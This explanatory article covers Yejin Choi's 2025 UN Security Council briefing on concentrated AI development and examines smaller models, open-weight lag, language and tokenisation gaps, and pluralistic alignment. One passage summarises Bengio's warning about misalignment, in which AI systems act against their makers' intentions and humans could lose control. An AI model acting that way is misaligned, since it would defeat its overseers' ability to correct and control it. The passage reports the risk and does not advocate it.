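# Yejin Choi's briefing to the UN Security Council on artificial intelligence, September 2025

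## The Security Council debate and what Choi said

On 24 September 2025 Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford University, briefed the United Nations Security Council on artificial intelligence (AI). The Council, the fifteen-member UN body with primary responsibility for international peace and security, met that afternoon to discuss what AI means for that task. Choi spoke third, after UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. Much of the debate concerned weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation, but Choi argued that progress in AI depends too heavily on size and that this concentrates control of it in a few companies and countries. She said governments should fund the science, shared infrastructure and training that would let others take part.

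### The meeting and its purpose

The meeting, the Council's 10,005th, was an open debate. At a "briefing", invited speakers address the Council and its members may respond. At a "debate", states with a direct stake in the subject may also ask to speak. At an "open debate", any UN member may ask to speak, according to the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2024), its guide to its own working methods. Many states asked to speak, and although South Korea had told delegations to keep to three minutes each, Türkiye's deputy foreign minister said at a resumed sitting that the debate was on its third day, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript.

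South Korea called the meeting because it held the Council's presidency that month. The presidency rotates monthly in the English alphabetical order of the members' names, and the country holding it usually picks a theme for a "signature event". President Lee Jae Myung chaired the meeting in person. According to South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he was the first Korean president to chair a Council meeting.

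In *Letter dated 19 September 2025 from the Permanent Representative*, the country's ambassador to the UN, Jihoon Cha (2025), gave the reasons in a concept note, the short paper a presidency uses to frame a debate. AI can help peacekeepers, give early warning of crises and monitor the spread of weapons, but it can also be used for disinformation, cyberattacks and the design of new weapons of mass destruction. Because AI was spreading quickly into military decision-making and weapons, South Korea wanted a discussion at the highest level. It also thought the Council could draw attention to dangers outside the remit of other UN bodies. South Korea could build on its earlier work, having hosted a general AI summit and a summit on military AI in Seoul in 2024 and co-sponsored a General Assembly resolution on military AI.

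Cha put four questions to the member states:

- How can states use AI to advance peace and security, and how should they guide its development to that end?
- How can the Council help to ensure that those who apply AI do so responsibly and within international law, and that AI supports peace processes, conflict prevention, peace operations, recovery after conflict and early warning, especially in fragile regions?
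- Which risks from the misuse of AI are most urgent, and what can the Council do about them with the powers it has?
- How can the Council strengthen the work on responsible AI already under way at the UN and elsewhere?

Some Council members wanted it to keep up with AI, while others preferred to leave the subject to the General Assembly and specialised forums, according to *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a preview by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work. Russia in particular worried that Council discussions could pre-empt talks on autonomous weapons and on the security of information technology. Some members, especially the African ones, wanted to discuss the digital divide between rich and poor countries, which made Choi's talk about access to AI relevant to a debate about security.

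### What the Council had already heard

This was the Council's third formal meeting on AI. Britain had convened the first in July 2023 and the United States the second in December 2024. South Korea classed both as briefings, so it could call its own meeting the Council's first open debate on AI. Members had also held informal sessions, including one that South Korea organised with Greece and France in April 2025.

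The Council had heard complaints about concentration before Choi's. At the Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, warned governments against leaving AI development solely to private companies, the only actors with the computers, data and capital to build the strongest systems. At the Council's *9821st meeting* (2024), Fei-Fei Li, co-director of the Stanford institute that Choi joined four weeks later, said AI was concentrated in a few large corporations and countries because the systems need vast amounts of computing and data. She asked for heavy public investment and an international research institute. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed that data centres around the world jointly train free and open-source models on the cultural material of every language.

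Li and LeCun mainly looked for ways to spread the cost of building advanced AI. Choi wanted that too, but she also asked whether the cost had to be so high.

### Choi's work before the briefing

The question came out of her research. Choi grew up in South Korea, studied computer science at Seoul National University, and worked as a software developer for Microsoft in Seattle around 2000. She then earned a doctorate at Cornell in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. At Stony Brook University, she helped build a system that detected fake product reviews from clues such as their use of pronouns. She later became a professor at the University of Washington and a senior research manager at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

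Choi became known for her work on common sense, the knowledge of how the world works that people rely on but seldom state, such as that a dropped glass will probably break. In Stanford HAI's interview *Yejin Choi* (2025), she recalled that colleagues looked down on the problem because earlier attempts had failed. She thought it worth another try, partly because researchers by then had far more data and computing power. Her own field had therefore benefited from the growth that she would later ask the Council to depend on less. The work won her a MacArthur Fellowship, a large American research award, in 2022.

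Her second interest is human values. Work with moral philosophers, including John Tasioulas at Oxford, led her to study how language models make moral decisions. That led her to pluralistic alignment, which means designing AI to reflect the differing values of many people and societies. She said in the interview that developers often assume a question has a single "gold" answer, while real answers vary with cultural norms. She also said she wanted to design models that need less data and computing, because current ones were too large, too expensive and within reach of only a few technology companies. Both parts of her message to the Council were already in her research plan eight months before the debate. That does not count against the message, but it means she was asking governments to fund the kind of science she does.

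Her written briefing and South Korea's list of speakers give only her Stanford posts, but she very probably also worked for NVIDIA, the leading maker of chips for training AI models. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence announced her appointment on 16 January 2025 and described her as a senior director at NVIDIA (Stanford HAI, 2025). *Professor Yejin Choi*, an undated speaker page from the Vector Institute, a Canadian research institute, lists her as both a Stanford professor and an NVIDIA "distinguished scientist". It also mentions her place on Time magazine's 2025 list of influential people in AI, so it postdates that list. The two pages probably fall on either side of the briefing, though neither dates from September. If she did hold the NVIDIA post, it hardly explains her argument, since a chipmaker profits from the dependence on computing power that she criticised.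 Her ties to the company continued. *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI* (Dina, 2026) reported the launch of a company that she co-founded with Carlos Guestrin while remaining a Stanford professor.

### The argument of the briefing

Most of the argument depends on a few technical terms. A model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. Those examples are its training data, which for a language model are mostly text. Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. Scaling means improving AI by using more data, more compute and larger models. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks that researchers use to compare models.

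Choi (2025), in *A Call for Expanding the AI Frontier for All*, began with praise. AI was achieving things that had seemed impossible a few years before, and what moved her most was its help to scientific discovery, from medicine to the study of the natural world. (The quotations here follow her written text; the speech she delivered, to judge by the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), an automatic transcript, differs from it only in small points of wording.)

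She set this promise beside "scientific limits and societal choices". She did not explain the limits at this point, but turned to one of the choices, whether to pursue intelligence that is "not only powerful, but accessible, robust, and efficient". She said that when only a few have the means to build AI and benefit from it, everyone else is left "waiting at the door".

Then came the diagnosis. It runs in steps, and they are worth separating because they do not all need the same evidence:

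1. Breakthroughs in science seldom come from staying with one approach; new methods open new fields.
2. In AI, much of the energy and money has converged on a single approach, scaling.
3. Scaling has produced impressive results, but it has also led to a situation in which a handful of companies in a few countries build the most advanced models.
4. Most of the world therefore cannot experiment at the frontier, and science loses the ideas that other researchers and societies might have contributed.
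5. So governments and scientists should make room for other approaches, ones that are more adaptable, more resilient and open to more people.

Choi said the harm of concentration is that it "narrows both our science and who gets to shape it". The first concern is that with fewer people trying fewer methods, the field may miss something better. The second is that a small group decides what everybody else will use. If scaling keeps producing gains, the first concern weakens, because a field loses less by concentrating on a method that works, but the second does not weaken and may grow. Choi treated the two as one problem with one solution. She gave no figures and named no company, model or study, which is normal for a speech of a few minutes but means that each step of her argument depends on evidence from elsewhere.

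She then turned from the diagnosis to access, her "north star", and broke it into four questions: who can build advanced AI, who can use it, whose voices it includes and whose values it reflects. Her answer had two parts, which she called dimensions.

The first dimension is smaller AI. Choi asked for methods that "do more with less", such as systems that learn from far less data, adapt through interaction, and recognise what they do not know. Her inspiration was children, who pick up common sense by observing the world, not by reading endless text. If such systems performed well, researchers, institutions and governments anywhere could work at the frontier. That depends heavily on how well they perform, and also on what "smaller" means. A model that is cheap to run may still have been expensive to create, so a country that can afford to run it may be no nearer to building its own.

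The second dimension is AI that represents and serves all communities. Leading models, she said, do worse in many languages other than English and reflect narrow cultural assumptions, which shuts whole communities out of the benefits. She argued that developers cannot fix these problems by patching the gaps afterwards and have to rethink the training data, the learning objectives (what training rewards a model for) and the methods of evaluation. She acknowledged that the science for this does not exist yet. Nobody has settled what real fluency in a language would mean for an AI system, how to measure whether a system fits the values of different societies, or who should take part in these decisions.

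Choi closed with three requests to governments and international bodies. She asked them to fund high-risk research that companies tend to avoid because they focus on short-term profit. She also asked them to build shared public infrastructure: open datasets in many languages, benchmarks that test for cultural breadth, and compute for universities and countries that would otherwise lack it. Finally, she asked them to prioritise capacity-building through fellowships, training programmes and joint institutes. Capacity-building is the UN's term for helping countries gain the skills, institutions and equipment to use and develop a technology.

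Of South Korea's four questions, Choi answered half of the first, on how states should guide the development of AI. Her text does not contain the words "peace" or "weapon". Guterres drew more of a connection to peace than she did. His four priorities were human control over the use of force, rules for AI, the integrity of information, and closing the gap between countries in their capacity to use and build AI. He presented the last as a way to foster stability.

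### Bengio's briefing and where the two part

Bengio, who spoke by video link, chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, backed by 30 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD. He began by saying that if past trends continued, some AI systems could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks in as little as five years, perhaps ten, and that companies' use of AI in AI research might make this happen sooner. But he said scientists did not know how to design systems that would reliably follow instructions and do no harm.

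He drew three risks from the report. The first was that very capable AI could concentrate power, giving a few companies, countries or individuals a global economic, political or military advantage. The second was malicious use, as AI lowers the barriers to chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and persuasive disinformation. The third was misalignment, in which a system acts against its makers' intentions or society's norms. At the extreme, humans could lose control of AI. He thought governments should plan for that outcome even if its probability was small.

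To address these risks, he wanted much more research into safe AI, of the kind he had begun at LawZero, a nonprofit he had recently founded. He also wanted technical means for countries to verify that others keep their agreements, as with nuclear arms, and international "red lines" against unacceptable uses. Governments, he argued, should have what the United Nations press summary *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General* calls "substantial oversight and control".

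Both briefers told the Council that too few hands hold advanced AI, and both wanted public money for research and benefits that reach the whole world. They disagreed, without saying so, about why concentration is bad: Bengio feared what the few could do with such power, while Choi regretted what everyone else could not do without it. He thought the most urgent defect of AI was that nobody can guarantee its behaviour, and she thought it was that most of humanity has no part in making it. Choi used the word "risk" twice in her text, both times to say that scientists should take risks.

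Bengio and Choi also relied on different expectations about scaling. Bengio's forecast extends the recent trend of rapid gains, much of which came from larger models and more compute. Choi held that the field needs other methods. The two views are compatible, but a listener who is more confident that the trend will continue will find Bengio's warnings more pressing and Choi's alternatives less necessary for science.

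The remedies are harder to reconcile. Choi wanted strong systems to become cheap enough for institutions and governments everywhere to build, but that would also make them easier for criminals and terrorists to obtain, which is Bengio's second risk. Tight government control might reduce the danger, but strict rules can be expensive to meet and could leave the field to the large companies, when Choi wanted to open it to others. Bengio touched on the problem when he said one of his goals was for everyone on the planet to develop AI safely, but Choi did not discuss misuse.

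## Scaling, concentration and the case for smaller AI

Choi argues for smaller AI on the grounds that investment has converged on scaling, which takes resources that few organisations have, so those few shape the science. She also argues that discovery needs a variety of approaches, and that smaller systems that learn from less data would let more people take part. There is strong evidence that scaling is expensive, but only thin evidence that this concentration has led to lost discoveries. Whether smaller systems would widen participation depends largely on where they get their ability.

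### What scale costs

Training a language model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, while it processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Researchers estimate the compute this takes with a simple rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The result is a number of arithmetic operations. For each token, the model uses each parameter in about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction. The training program then uses each parameter in about four more to work out how to correct the model.

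Training a hypothetical model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. Training another hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁴, or 50,000 times as many, because it has 100 times the parameters and 500 times the text. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly what NVIDIA's H100 achieves in practice, would train the smaller model in three and a half days. The larger one would take the same chip about 475 years, so its developer would need thousands of chips working together.

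Companies seldom publish both numbers for their best models. Meta did for Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download and run its trained parameters, or weights. Training its 405 billion parameters on about 15 trillion tokens took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. For 2026, a rough estimate is possible for Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) lists it as having 1.1 trillion parameters, of which it uses 55 billion for any one token, and only those 55 billion count in the rule. Assuming Amazon used as much text as Meta did, training Ergo took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations. The total computation is higher, since the rule leaves out failed runs, experiments and later stages of training.

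The premise about resources therefore holds, but the one about convergence is only roughly true. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) observes that language modelling has become more compute-intensive over the past decade and that many people regard it as the preserve of technology giants. But scaling methods vary. On the assumption above, Ergo took about a seventh of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B and is a far better model. It saves compute by using only a small part of the model for each token. The companies that scale are also looking for ways to get better results with less compute.

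### What scaling has achieved

Scaling has continued to produce remarkable results over the past year, which makes Choi's claim about lost discoveries harder to defend. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google, mentions AI-assisted, computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. It also mentions a reported formalization of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture that bears on prime numbers, in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Choi told the Council that AI's help to scientific discovery moved her most, and much of that help now comes from scaling, which she wanted the field to rely on less.

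These results do not refute Choi, because her claim is about ideas that nobody tried, and no one can count those. But they raise the standard for any alternative, which now has to compete with a method that is helping mathematicians make progress on famous problems.

Small-scale research can at least show whether new ideas work when nobody can raise a score by adding more data. The BabyLM challenge, a yearly contest, creates almost exactly those conditions and also tests Choi's comparison with children.

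### Learning from as few words as a child

Since 2023, the organisers of the BabyLM contest have invited researchers to train language models on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder category. These limits are based on the amount of language children hear. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026), which reviews the contest, cites research finding that children process grammar much as adults do by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words. Companies train large models on trillions of words, and one trillion is 20,000 times what a five-year-old has heard. Choi was right about the quantities. Children learn much more than these models do from a given amount of data.

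The contest's main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the higher probability to the grammatical sentence, so random guessing would score about 0.5. Individual people score about 0.9. The best entry that Bazin and colleagues reviewed, GPT-BERT, scored 0.81 after training on 10 million words and 0.86 after training on 100 million.

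That comparison makes the model look closer to human than it is. Most entrants train their models on the same text several times, which no child experiences. A third of GPT-BERT's training text came from Cosmopedia, a collection written by a larger AI model. Scores also drop on the rarer constructions that linguists cite to argue that children must be born with some knowledge of grammar. On a test of these constructions, a model of an older design scored 0.65 after training on 10 million words, and it barely beat chance at forming questions, even with more text.

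Grammar is also only a small part of what people want from AI. In the 2025 round, some entries matched a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on BLiMP, a test of grammar, but Charpentier and colleagues found that all of them fell short of it, and of people, on GLUE, a set of tasks that test understanding. The organisers also considered testing the models with prompts alone but decided against it, because models trained on so little text cannot reliably pick up a task from a prompt. This is a serious limit, since most people use AI by prompting it, and earlier research suggests that the ability appears only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

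Choi said that children learn by observing the world, and she wanted systems that adapt through interaction. BabyLM has tested simple versions of both ideas. In its category for models that learn from pictures as well as text, no entry beat the organisers' reference models in 2024, and the only entry in 2025 did worse than them. In a category added in 2025, a larger model corrected or graded what the small one wrote, and the organisers concluded that this is not yet as effective as plain training on text. Captioned photographs offer much less than a child gets from living among objects and people, so Choi's idea may still be right, but it is a long way from a working method. Bazin and colleagues found that models of the same design got the same BLiMP score whether they were trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children or the same amount of Wikipedia. Children's advantage over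 these models must therefore lie in how they learn, or in something around the words that the models cannot use.

The contest gives Choi better support on variety and participation. The most effective entries of 2025 changed the model's design or its training objective, and extra compute was not strongly related to the score in the two text-only categories. But in the 100-million-word category, no entry beat GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner. The 32 models came from 26 countries, including Ethiopia, the Philippines and Romania, but none in Latin America. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) kept the word limits for the fourth round and added a category for English, Dutch and Chinese. More people do take part when the equipment is cheap, but so far they are working on models that few would use in place of a large one.

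### Where small models get their strength

Small models that do match large ones usually have help. The kind of help matters a great deal because Choi wanted people everywhere to build advanced AI as well as use it.

A team that trains a small model independently, as most BabyLM entrants do, needs nothing from frontier AI companies. Its model is unlikely to match theirs on every task, but it may not need to. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on the phone without a signal.

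Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. It can be cheap because somebody else has already paid for most of the training. But people who can only distil must wait for another organisation to train the next large model, and their smaller models inherit the larger model's gaps as well as its skills.

A small model can also call on large ones while it works. Choi's best-documented result takes this approach. It appears in *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025), a paper released two months after the briefing that gives her affiliation as NVIDIA. *ToolOrchestra* starts from Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters, and gives it web search, a program for running code, and access to other models, including GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model. For each question, the small model plans a step, calls a tool and reads the result, repeating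 this for up to 50 rounds.

The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards good outcomes. Wrong answers earned no reward, and the reward for a correct answer depended on its cost, its speed and how well the choice of tools fitted the user's stated preferences. Training used 16 H100 chips, which many universities could afford. The main test was Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions from many disciplines. The costs below are averages over that benchmark and a second one.

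| System | Humanity's Last Exam (%) | Average cost (US cents) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B alone | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B with basic tools | 4.7 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-8B with basic tools and other models | 30.6 | 27.6 |
| Orchestrator-8B (Qwen3-8B after training, same tools and models) | 37.1 | 9.2 |
| GPT-5 with basic tools | 35.1 | 30.2 |

Orchestrator-8B beat GPT-5 at less than a third of the cost, but most of its score came from the models it could call. Access to them raised the untrained Qwen3-8B's score by 26 points. Training added another 6.5 points and cut the cost by two thirds. When Su and colleagues replaced the callable models with a set that excluded GPT-5, Orchestrator-8B still did better than any other model using that set, but its score fell to 22.0%.

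The same study is relevant to another of Choi's wishes, for systems that "recognize what they do not know". Researchers usually test this by measuring calibration. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Su and colleagues did not test calibration, but deciding when to ask for help takes a similar kind of judgement. On a benchmark of tasks such as looking up flights, the trained model called GPT-5 in only about 40% of its steps and still outscored a system that used GPT-5 for every step. It may have learned to save money more than to recognise its limits, since the training directly rewarded lower spending.

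Choi has described a similar success with a microbiology and immunology team at Stanford that wanted a cheaper way to use OpenAI's models. She told Bloomberg that she and Carlos Guestrin built a small model that learned to use OpenAI's older models and did better than GPT-5 on the team's projects, according to *Noeri raises $110M to help companies build living AI systems that self-improve* (Wheatley, 2026). The account gives no numbers. If it is right, a laboratory with a modest budget can get excellent results on its own problems, though it would still be renting most of the intelligence from a frontier company.

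### Open-weight models as another route

People without a frontier company's budget can also get strong AI by downloading it. Raschka measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, which people can use only through the developer. For each open-weight model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on an index that combines several benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. Ergo was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model; Kimi's was 64 days at release. The measure excludes models that companies have not released, so open-weight models are probably further behind the true frontier.

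The lag also varies with the task. Barry put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. In everyday work the lag may matter little. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged that two Chinese open-weight models could do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's commercial success.

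This complicates the case for smaller AI, because these models are products of scaling. If a research group in Nairobi or Lima can download a model three months behind the best, it can already experiment close to the frontier without waiting for a new science of learning.

But downloading such a model is easier than running it. At one byte per parameter, Ergo's 1.1 trillion parameters take up 1.1 terabytes, more than the combined memory of a dozen H100 chips. Building one is harder still. *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture by Lambert (2026), lists 18 key open-weight releases since 2023. Chinese companies made eleven of them, American companies five and the French company Mistral two, and all those since the start of 2024 came from China or the United States. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full information about training data that the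 standard definition of open-source AI requires. Others can therefore use and adapt these models but cannot reproduce them. Access to models has spread much faster than the ability to build them, and the developers can stop releasing them at any time.

Large models also have weaknesses that scaling has not removed. Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When the researchers required correct answers across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average fell to 85.8%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. The researchers built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the rates do not describe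 everyday use.

The result fits Choi's view that machines lack something children get from looking at the world, but it does not show that smaller systems would be more reliable. Kelly and colleagues also tested the companies' faster models, which scored as low as 18.6% on the stricter measure.

### Noeri and the plural of intelligence

In November 2026 the argument became the basis of a business, Noeri, founded by Choi and Guestrin. In their statement *The plural of intelligence*, they imagine many different AI systems, each made and owned by the people who best understand the problem it is for. They want to avoid a single superintelligence controlled by a few people, with blind spots that everyone would share. In her briefing, Choi had made much the same complaints about concentration.

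The company shares Choi's preference for many specialised systems. A customer builds AI from its own data, and the system keeps learning from the customer's work. It can change its instructions and tools, choose a different model for each step or, where worthwhile, train a new one. Dina reports that a person approves each change and the customer owns the result. Noeri lists distillation and learning from limited data among its research subjects, so it is pursuing some of the science that Choi described to the Council. But its systems also work with closed models, and a customer that uses those still depends on the companies that make them.

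Choi spoke to the Council about researchers, institutions and governments that cannot afford to build advanced AI, whereas Noeri's customers are mainly companies. Noeri also wants its systems to work with scientists. Its founders now describe the danger of concentration as a commercial risk. They compare a centralised AI to a consultant who also advises all of a firm's competitors and can change the terms at will.

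Choi had asked governments to fund the research that markets neglect, but it was private investors who put $110 million into Noeri less than fourteen months later. One of them was NVIDIA, which would sell more chips if thousands of smaller customers trained their own models.

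## Languages, cultures and values in AI systems

Choi's first dimension, smaller AI, depends on her second, AI that serves all communities, because a cheap model is of little use to people whose language it handles badly. She supports the second with three claims: leading models serve many languages badly, their cultural assumptions are narrow, and "patching gaps after the fact" cannot fix these flaws. The evidence for the first claim is very strong, and several studies support the second. The third is a prediction about which remedies will work, and the evidence supports it better for some languages than for others.

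### The size of the language gap

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested 53 models released between May 2024 and June 2026 on 30 languages. In the main test, a model translates an English sentence into another language and then back into English. Three AI judges score from 0 to 1 how much of the meaning was kept, and their average scores agree fairly well with those of professional linguists. Across models, Portuguese averaged 0.89 and German 0.88, while Quechua averaged 0.30 and Fijian 0.29. The English sentences are the same for every language, so the scores are comparable, though part of the gap may reflect how much a language differs from English.

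*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) reports a similar test, in which the leading open-weight models scored more than 88 points on well-served languages and fewer than 50 on poorly served ones. Translations that score below 80 generally need human review. Both tests start from English text, so they don't cover things a Fijian speaker might want to write but an English speaker would not.

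Choi asked what meaningful fluency in a language would look like. Burkert and colleagues partly answer this by distinguishing fluent writing from the ability to tell correct sentences from incorrect ones. A model may write Finnish like a native speaker and still accept "Thaimaaseen" for "to Thailand", where the correct form is "Thaimaahan". For each language, linguists wrote sentences that at least two of five weaker models misjudged, and the researchers kept 100 of the hardest, half of which contained errors. The best model scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Models scored between 0.68 and 0.94 on sentences not chosen for difficulty, so they catch ordinary mistakes but miss subtler ones.

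### Where the gap comes from

The main cause is the amount of text. English makes up 41% of the pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use for training, and Fijian makes up about 0.0001%. Burkert and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between a language's translation score and the logarithm of its share, so each tenfold increase in share goes with roughly the same gain in score. Maltese is an exception. Its share is only 0.003%, but it scores about 0.74, probably because it is an official language of the European Union and so has many careful translations.

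The second cause is how models split text into tokens. Most developers build the list of tokens by byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most common neighbouring pair into a new token. Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, illustrate this with "she shakes shoes", which has 16 characters including spaces. The first merge joins "s" and "h", the second adds the space before "sh", and the third joins "e" and "s", which leaves nine tokens. A language that is rare in the text used to build the list gets few merges, so its words stay in small pieces, and even a single character may take several tokens.

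This makes the language more expensive to use, because companies charge by the token. The sentence "The clinic opens at eight tomorrow morning, so please bring your child's vaccination card and arrive a few minutes early to register" takes about 25 tokens in English. The table estimates what it would take in three other languages, using the average ratios that Churchill and Skiena measured for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The price, $2.50 per million input tokens, comes from *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026). The last column shows how many such sentences fit into the 128,000 tokens that GPT-4o can take in at once.

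| Language | Ratio to English | Tokens | Cost of a million such sentences | Sentences that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 25 | $63 | 5,120 |
| Hindi | 1.59 | 40 | $99 | 3,220 |
| Amharic (Ethiopia) | 5.91 | 148 | $369 | 866 |
| Shan (Myanmar) | 8.10 | 203 | $506 | 632 |

An Ethiopian clinic would therefore pay almost six times as much as an English-speaking one to send the same message, and the model could take in only a sixth as much of the clinic's records. In *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (2023), Ahia, Kumar and colleagues had already found that speakers of many languages were paying OpenAI more for worse results.

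Roy and colleagues found that programming lessons in Bengali took 1.56 times as many tokens as in English with GPT-4o, but about 4.5 times as many with two older open-weight models, Qwen2.5 and Mistral 7B. A school that runs one of these open-weight models on its own computer avoids per-token charges, but the extra tokens still slow the model down and fill its memory sooner.

Poor tests help to hide these problems. Developers often measure progress in other languages by translating English exams. Skorobogat and colleagues compared six versions of leading open-weight models on a translated mathematics contest. The rankings closely matched those on an English mathematics contest (a correlation of 0.94) but had almost no relation to users' ratings of the models' answers in other languages (−0.09). One model's errors in French, Russian and Thai all came from faulty reasoning, not from misunderstanding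 the language. Six models are a small sample, but the results show that a company can raise its "multilingual" score by improving its model's mathematics.

### Whether newer models are closing it

Newer models have narrowed the gap quickly. Burkert and colleagues divided their languages into three groups of ten. From the earliest models to the latest, the average score rose from 0.33 to 0.51 for the least-served group and from 0.82 to 0.85 for the best-served group. The best recent models reach about 0.74 on the least-served languages. Letting a model reason before it answers, which needs no new foundations, improved translation in all 27 comparisons, but by only 0.05 on average.

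Tokenisation has improved too. OpenAI roughly doubled its list of tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and in Churchill and Skiena's figures the ratio fell from 4.83 to 1.59 for Hindi and from 8.44 to 1.96 for Telugu, another large Indian language. The ratio for Shan fell from 15.33 but is still 8.10. Churchill and Skiena also added tokens for 12 languages to a finished Llama model without retraining it. The model often processed the shortened text much as it had the original, but they think it is better to choose good tokens before training.

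Whether this counts against Choi depends on what she meant by "foundations". She included training data, so a developer who collects far more Amharic text is arguably doing what she asked. If she meant that progress needs a new way for models to learn, she was wrong about most of the languages in the test, because the gains came from companies that were still scaling.

Choi may still be right about the least-served languages. The best models score 0.74 on them, below the 0.82 that the earliest models averaged on the best-served group. Little more text can be collected in Fijian or Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, so models that learn from less data would help most there. The benchmark also excludes languages without a settled written standard, such as Kurdish. Models probably do worse in these languages, and few people are measuring how much worse.

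### Whose values the models show

The best evidence on culture comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025), a study led by researchers at Meta. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people, chosen to represent the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants saw everyday requests to a chatbot and picked the answer they liked best from four. Some answers differed along two dimensions on which societies differ in the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll: religion and tradition versus secular reasoning, and security versus self-expression. In reply to "I'm struggling with a loss", for example, one answer might offer the support of faith and another might say that healing takes time.

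The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 models. People's preferences varied widely in every country, but almost all the models' English answers were secular and favoured self-expression. They matched only 41% of people's preferences. This narrow range of answers therefore excludes many Americans as well as people abroad. The tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi. The study did not cover Africa, the Middle East or East Asia.

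One cause is the later stage of training, in which a model learns to produce the kind of answer that human raters prefer when they compare several. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites research finding that this moves models towards the opinions of liberal, richer and more educated people, and away from those of older and religious people. Zhang and colleagues found that hiring a wider range of raters is not enough to correct this, because raters can choose only among the answers they see. In 60% to 80% of cases, a set of four answers from a model contained no traditional answer, or none that put security first.

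To solve this, they asked one model to write four answers "that represent diverse values". The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and models then learned the neglected preferences better under every training method they tried. The models could already produce such answers but seldom did so by default. This is evidence against Choi's third claim, because a change late in training brought out something the model had already learned. But a late change cannot bring out what the training data never contained, which is the difficulty with Fijian.

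### Three forms of pluralism

A developer who wants a model to respect different values still has to decide how it should behave. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), which Choi co-wrote and her doctoral student at the time led, argues that ordinary training aims at the average preference and treats disagreement as noise. It sets out three options that handle disagreement differently. Suppose a user asks, "My parents object to the person I want to marry. Should I go ahead?"

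An *Overton pluralistic* model, named after the political term for the range of acceptable opinion, gives all the reasonable answers. The paper counts an answer as reasonable if there is some evidence for it or if large groups of people would agree with it. The model might say the user could go ahead, wait and try to win the parents over, or give way because a marriage joins two families. This approach suits requests for advice, but somebody has to decide what is reasonable, and a careless choice gives weak views the same standing as strong ones.

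A *steerable* model answers faithfully from whatever viewpoint it is given. It might advise a user to wait for their parents' consent if asked to reason from a tradition that puts family duty first, or to go ahead without it if asked to put individual freedom first. This suits people who want an assistant that shares their outlook, but a broad label such as a nationality can produce a stereotype. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared three leading models' advice on personal dilemmas with survey data from ten countries. The advice was generally more individualist than the survey answers, most of all for Nigeria. For Japan it was more collectivist, matching an old image of the country better than its people's current views.

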